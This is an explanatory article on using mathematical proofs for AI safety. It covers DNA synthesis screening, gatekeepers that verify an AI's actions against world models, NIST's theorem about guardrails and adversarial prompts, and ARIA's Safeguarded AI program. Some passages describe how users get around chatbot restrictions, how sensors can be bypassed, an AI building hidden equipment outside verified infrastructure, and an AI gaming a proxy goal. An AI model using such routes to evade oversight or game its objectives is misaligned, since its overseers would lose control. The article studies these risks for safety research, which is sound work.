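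The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly and worked with people across the industry on updates, which companies then deployed. These greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the original protein. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), only some of the updated tools could detect the proteins of concern, and Wittmann and colleagues expect that progress in protein design will soon require stronger tools.

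The update changed what counts as a match, but a proof about the new rule would still not cover a harmful protein that the rule misses. The measured improvement also depends on predicting which variants would work, since nobody can read that from the sequence. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which proteins of concern people might create in the future is a significant challenge.

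Some researchers aim for statistical guarantees instead. *CRC-Screen* (2026) concerns certified screening for hazards from groups of organisms unlike those used to set up the test. Guarantees of this kind limit how often a screen misses hazards, provided that future orders resemble the test data or differ from it in a known way. But an attacker would deliberately choose an order that differs in an unexpected way.

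### The cost of refusing what nobody understands

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson uses DNA screening as an example in a broader argument against relying on proofs for AI safety. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that proofs about harmful DNA are out of reach for the near future.

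This is a strong argument against proving the statement on the right of the table. But one reader of the post objected that supporters of proof had also proposed something narrower, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens." Proving this narrower statement, on the left of the table, would not require simulating a body.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposals that Dickson criticized, agreed that nobody can tell for every sequence whether it is safe. He replied that in such cases people should be "incredibly conservative" and that whoever builds a system must show that it is safe. For example, a synthesizer could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a public body that had approved it. The statement to prove would then be

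made(s) implies approved(s)

A rule that the synthesizer may make only approved orders doesn't use the word "harmful", and proving that a program follows it is as easy as proving that it follows the rule about a list. Requiring approval also protects against unknown hazards, as long as nobody approves one by mistake. However, the synthesizer will refuse every harmless order that nobody has approved yet.

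Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA, a free screening system, on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had produced. The system would have refused 0.41% and allowed another 0.91% with an alert. All the refused genes were closely related to a listed hazard. About 96% of the sequences had no match.

Those 96% go through automatically under SecureDNA's rule but need approval under Omohundro's, because a sequence without a match is not necessarily safe. At one hour of expert time per case, reviewing SecureDNA's refusals would take about 600 hours, and reviewing all 150,000 sequences about 75 years of full-time work.

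A public body could reduce the work by approving well-studied genes in bulk, but researchers often order DNA sequences because they are new. About 6 million of the 67 million letters in the SecureDNA test were for data storage, which uses DNA to record computer files, so nobody could have listed those sequences in advance.

The reviewers would also face Dickson's problem, since they cannot predict the effects of a new sequence either. Approving everything that resembled no known hazard would largely reproduce the existing screening. Refusing everything they could not show to be safe would block much of biology, including work on vaccines during an outbreak. A rule this strict would be safe but would prevent treatment, as would too wide a range of insulin sensitivities.

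Omohundro's approach is more practical for a small class of sequences that are already under suspicion. He compares it to high-security laboratories, where committees must approve risky work. SecureDNA similarly refuses listed hazards by default, but a laboratory with a biosafety officer's permission can present a certificate and receive them. The system then depends on the officer's judgment and the laboratory's honesty, much as the Little Bird helicopter depended on the people who held its keys.

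### What cryptography can prove about screening

Customers may not want to show their sequences to a screening service, because a sequence can be a trade secret. The service may not want to publish its list, which could help people with bad intentions. SecureDNA compares the sequences with the list without revealing either. An ordinary hash would not hide them well enough, because the stretches of DNA are short and someone could hash many guesses and look for matches. So the system uses a secret number k, which neither the DNA company nor the database has.

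In simplified form, the company's computer turns a stretch of DNA into a number h, chooses a random number β and sends hᵝ to a key server. The key server raises this to the power k and sends back hᵝᵏ. The company's computer then removes β:

(hᵝᵏ)^(1/β) = hᵏ

The key server never receives h or reveals k to the company. The database contains hᵏ for each hazard, so it can check for a match without access to the DNA sequence behind any value. To prevent the theft of k, SecureDNA divides it among several servers. With five servers, for example, any three can do the calculation together, but the shares held by one or two reveal nothing about k. As with Signal, the security proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard.

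The database also returns a signed and dated record of how many stretches it checked and which version of the list it used. A company can use this record as evidence that it screened an order, but not that the DNA is harmless.

The cryptographic proofs did not cover the whole system. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, examined the protocols that the software actually used. Since the documentation did not describe these precisely, the researchers had to work them out partly from the source code. They identified four goals:

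- The list of hazards stays secret.
- Customers' orders stay secret.
- The company receives a correct answer about whether an order is on the list.
- The company can tell whether a customer has permission for a listed sequence.

Using a symbolic model like the one for Signal's handshake, the team found that SecureDNA's own authentication protocol let the company's computer verify the servers but did not let the servers verify who was contacting them. This weakened the limits on each user's queries, which help keep the list secret. The underlying cryptography was sound. Sherman and colleagues designed and verified a repaired protocol, which SecureDNA adopted in version 1.1.0 of its software.

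A system could meet all four goals perfectly even if its list omitted a harmful sequence. The goals also apply only to orders that go through the system. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that if a synthesizer's owner opts out of screening, no software can stop the machine unless the hardware enforces screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that small synthesizers for individual laboratories could move production outside the companies' checks. James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, therefore favors several layers of control, including checks by manufacturers on who buys their machines, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Sherman and colleagues reported that, when they wrote their paper, no law required anyone to screen DNA orders.

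## The proposal to prove AI systems safe in the physical world

The idea that a DNA synthesizer should not run without a proof of safety comes from a much larger plan. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work people can, by surrounding it with machines that operate only with a proof of safety. Data centers would run only programs certified as safe, drones would fly only with a proof that the flight is safe, and chip factories would sell processors only after similar checks. The plan relies on the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore use designs from an AI they do not trust if the designs come with proofs.

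Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), a group of 17 that includes Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more careful version a year later in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group argues that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, for example, but users found ways around its restrictions within a day. The group would like AI to become safer as bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders also rely on tested materials and wide safety margins, so the comparison supports mathematical models more than it supports proofs.

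### A gatekeeper for an AI's actions

A guaranteed safe system has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the model.

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a town's water tank. The tank holds 1,000 cubic meters and now contains 700. The safety specification is that it never overflows. According to the world model, at most 40 cubic meters an hour flow in while the valve is open, and the town uses at least 10. After t hours with the valve open, the tank therefore contains at most

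700 + (40 − 10)t

If the AI proposes to open the valve for 8 hours, the tank will reach at most 940, and the verifier accepts. If it proposes 12 hours, the tank could reach 1,060, and the verifier refuses.

A gatekeeper is a program or device between the AI and the valve that lets an action through only if the verifier has accepted a proof, or a low enough bound on the probability of harm. If nothing gets through, a simple backup program closes the valve. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a version in secure hardware, which they call a "provable contract." The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the gatekeeper checks only its proposed actions.

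Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. The table gives some of their levels.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
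| Safety specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: fuzzing | 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

On this scale, the proofs for the 123 open-source libraries reach level 9 for the verifier but only about level 3 for the specification. One system can also combine levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

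For gatekeepers to make powerful AI safe, four things have to be true:

- People can specify harm.
- They can model the world accurately enough.
- People or AI systems can find proofs about systems of that size.
- The real system stays within the model once it is running.

### Specifying harm

An AI could obey a rule against overflow by keeping the tank empty, but then the town would have no water. The designers could add a minimum level, but the AI might then leave the same water in the tank until it went stale. Each new rule covers only a harm that somebody has thought of. Young's argument that any specification of "harm" is incomplete matters more for a general-purpose AI, which can act in far more ways than a valve.

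Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, since the effect of advice depends on who follows it and when. They could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm can also fail once an AI optimizes strongly for it. For example, an AI with the goal of reducing hospital admissions could achieve it by making hospitals harder to get into.

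Even harm to other software is difficult to specify. One reader of Andrew Dickson's critique of such proofs asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. Every message the program sends might be ordinary, so the specification would have to describe every server the program might contact, including its bugs.

Supporters of the plan therefore want to begin with narrower rules. Engineers can fairly easily specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, or that an AI chip works only in certain places and stops working after a certain date. They can also specify what a whole system must do when they cannot specify its parts. For example, a specification can require that a car never hits a pedestrian, even though nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Another option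 is a cautious rule that forbids all harmful actions and some harmless ones.

Such rules could prevent a great deal of damage, especially from people who misuse AI. But an AI could obey all of them and still talk someone into a disastrous decision.

### Modeling the world

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool with about a million users, objects that someone would have to show that the world model matches the world, which may be no easier than showing that the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dickson adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules.

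Omohundro disagrees about physics. He argues that the known laws of particles and gravity cover everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has precise models that agree with experiments. He may be right about the laws, but engineers cannot use them to calculate how a town or a human body will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that the laws do not contain.

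Their main answer is to make models cautious, so that they allow for everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The proof must then hold in every case. The tank's model, for example, assumes only that the town uses at least 10 cubic meters of water an hour. As with insulin sensitivity, a wider range permits fewer actions. If the model allowed for a town that uses no water, the longest permitted filling time would fall from 10 hours to 7.5.

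Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous plan has to succeed in only one way, while a proof of safety has to cover every way things could go wrong. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own model.

Proponents argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety assumes something about the world, and that a model makes those assumptions explicit, so people can read and dispute them. Hatfield-Dodds is right that this does not make the assumptions true, but it does give people who know the tank, the grid or the patient something specific to object to.

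### Finding the proofs

Hatfield-Dodds considers it hopeless to prove anything useful about the inside of a large neural network. Even a small language model has a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that treated the parameters as exact real numbers would not apply to the program that actually runs. Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

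Omohundro responds that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems with a proof in mind. He and Tegmark expect that most of the powerful AI that people deploy will not be neural networks. A neural network might discover a better way to schedule trains, and an AI would then rewrite the method as an ordinary program that comes with its own proof. A gatekeeper makes even this rewriting unnecessary, because the proof for the tank is one line of arithmetic, whatever kind of system proposed the action.

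Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary programs will match neural networks at what neural networks do best, and so expects companies to keep using the networks. Building AI that only gives advice would not help much either, because anyone could connect it to a robot and repeatedly ask what the robot should do next. A gatekeeper could stop a dangerous command, but only if every such robot had one.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct, and cited seL4 as an example of the enormous effort involved. In 2026, AI agents removed much of that difficulty for software by proving properties of a whole operating system, of parsers that phones and browsers use, and of Signal's encryption. GPT-5's proofs about train brakes and reactor cooling suggest that AI can also find proofs about small physical models.

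These successes provide almost no support for the other three premises. The proofs about xv6 and libsignal use models of processors, for which designers publish exact rules, but nobody publishes such rules for a patient or a power grid. AI models helped write the specifications for Signal, but cryptographers had already spent decades working out how to define secrecy and authentication. Harm has no comparable definition that an AI could translate into Lean.

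### Impossibility theorems and NIST's result

Some researchers argue that no amount of skill at proving would be enough to prove every AI system safe or unsafe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property. If an AGI can carry out any computation, no method can determine in every case whether it is safe.

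*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. A gatekeeper does not need to certify every safe program, because it can refuse any program it has no proof for. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program is enough for safety, even if it also turns away some safe programs that people wanted to run.

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its researcher Apostol Vassilev. He summarizes it as showing that "no finite set of guardrails" can be "universally robust against adversarial prompts." Guardrails are rules and filters meant to stop an AI from, for example, explaining how to build a bomb. Adversarial prompts are messages designed to get past them.

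The theorem itself is more abstract. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a checker C, which outputs 1 only if a statement T is true and p is a valid proof of it. For any such checker, there is a true statement T about the prompts that a policy forbids such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The checker accepts no proof of T. The argument adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

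A policy that forbids one prompt forbids infinitely many, since an attacker can always put a harmless sentence in front of it. For any large number n, there are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each prints at most one text, so some forbidden prompts are not printed by any of them. If the checker accepted a proof that a particular forbidden prompt had this property, someone could write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, then prints the prompt it is about. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. It would therefore print a prompt that no program of at most n bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof.

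The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that print x, not whether x is harmful or whether a guardrail would stop it. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy is an interpretation that does not follow from the theorem. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a single finite rule that no prompt can evade, and the theorem is true of its checker too.

Guardrails are hard to build because people want the AI to refuse harmful requests but answer almost everything else. Vassilev gives the example of a request to show how people break banks' encryption, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. This ambiguity is a good practical reason to expect that attackers will keep finding new prompts. NIST advises searching for them constantly, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make each new attack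 require more resources than attackers have.

A gatekeeper on the water valve avoids the ambiguity because it does not interpret the prompt. It receives only a proposal to open the valve for 12 hours, which it refuses however cleverly an attacker words the request.

### Staying within the model

Suppose the gatekeeper approves 8 hours of filling, and then a repair crew shuts the main pipe into town. The town's water use drops from at least 10 cubic meters an hour to zero, and the tank reaches 1,020 cubic meters and overflows. The proof was correct, but the model no longer matched the town. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such changes to become more common because powerful AI will itself create new situations. The computer can also behave differently from its model, as Rowhammer attacks show.

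A runtime monitor could detect that the tank is filling too fast and close the valve, as long as the tank still has enough room. To counter deliberate interference, Tegmark, Omohundro and their co-authors propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. For example, the tank's flow meter could sign each reading with a key. If somebody opened the case, the meter would erase the key, and the gatekeeper would reject the unsigned readings and close the valve. But somebody could bypass the meter with a hose without being detected. Tamper detection therefore depends on the domain assumption that the designers anticipated how people might interfere.

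Young proposes safety limits that physical devices enforce regardless of what the software does. For example, an overflow pipe just below the rim of a tank drains excess water even if an attacker controls every computer in the building. Someone still has to make the pipe wide enough and keep leaves out of it, but an inspector can check both. It is harder to think of a similar device for an AI that writes messages or designs molecules.

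These defenses protect only the machines that have them. Another reader of Dickson's post pointed out that an AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. The future he envisions requires all AI systems to run on a single verified infrastructure, and he considers the period before it exists the most dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for worldwide standards under which powerful hardware would run only programs with proofs. Proofs can't determine whether governments would agree to such standards.

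### Probability bounds and model error

A proof of safety shows that no run of the model ever violates the specification. Often no such proof exists, because the model allows rare disasters. If the model treats the town's water use as random, for example, there is always a small chance that nearly everyone is away. The verifier can then at best prove a bound such as

P(overflow this year, if the model is right) ≤ 10⁻⁹

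The bound allows the tank to overflow, but only once in a billion years on average.

Suppose the engineers also think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. A wrong model might still do no harm, but the proof gives no protection in that case, so the engineers can guarantee only that

P(overflow this year) ≤ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻² = 0.010000001

Nearly all of this risk comes from possible error in the model. If AI agents found a better proof that lowered the bound to 10⁻¹², the total would hardly change, but measuring the town's water use for a week might halve it. Even if a wrong model led to an overflow only one time in ten, the risk would be about 1 in 1,000, a million times the proved bound.

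Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for errors that can arise at any time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps obeys its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step an hour and ε equal to one in a million, this is about 99.1% after a year. Even a flawless proof with no allowance for failure would leave a risk of up to 0.9% over that year.

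Bounds for a system's parts can mislead in a similar way. If two valves each fail once in 1,000 attempts to close, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. But if they share a power supply that is down one time in 10,000, and neither can close without it, both fail at least that often, which is 100 times the calculated rate. Independence is also a domain assumption, and it did not hold in Spain, where many power plants disconnected within seconds for the same reason.

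The value of ε has to come from experience with similar models, and little such experience exists for an AI that does something new. Where nobody can give a probability, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the proof cover a set of models instead of one. This protects against errors as long as one of the models in the set is right.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

ARIA, the British agency that funds the Keystone project, set out to build a gatekeeper and test it on real problems. It has committed £59 million to the program, Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple (2024) laid out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The program was meant to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

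Work began in mid-2024. Mathematicians and computer scientists were to develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A nonprofit would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning, and other teams would prepare trials of the gatekeeper. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as the intended test areas.

In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple said the agency had canceled the machine-learning part because general-purpose models would probably soon do the work that the £18 million was meant to pay for. He expected this because every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he had predicted. ARIA moved the money to the tools for modeling and proof.

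ARIA then dropped its second round of funding for trials on physical systems. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the trials were meant to show a much safer way to offer AI than an open chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but by the time ARIA dropped the round, they had done so. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also gives a political reason for the change, which is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time (*Safeguarded AI*). The program now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

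ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists the largest new item, a £20 million call for security software with machine-checked proofs. Each team can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and the latest deadline for proposals was October 31, 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each verified system. The plan resembles the program behind the Little Bird helicopter trial. Kathleen Fisher, who formerly led that program, is now ARIA's chief executive.

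Results for physical systems are still early. A start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process, and identified where a safeguarded AI might help. It is now working with companies to build and test such systems. HASH and these companies would still have to show that a guarantee proved in the model holds when a factory closes or a truck full of vaccine loses its cooling.

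ARIA gave up the original trials because AI advanced quickly and political agreement looked unlikely. It did so before the trials could show whether anyone can model an energy network well enough, so its changes of direction are not evidence that gatekeepers cannot work. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and the program runs until the end of 2027.

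Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so the program also funds tools that help people write and examine them. She adds that AI's value in this work still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. A checker can reject a bad proof from an untrustworthy AI, but if the same AI also helped write the model of the water tank, a person has to notice that the model omits the repair crew.
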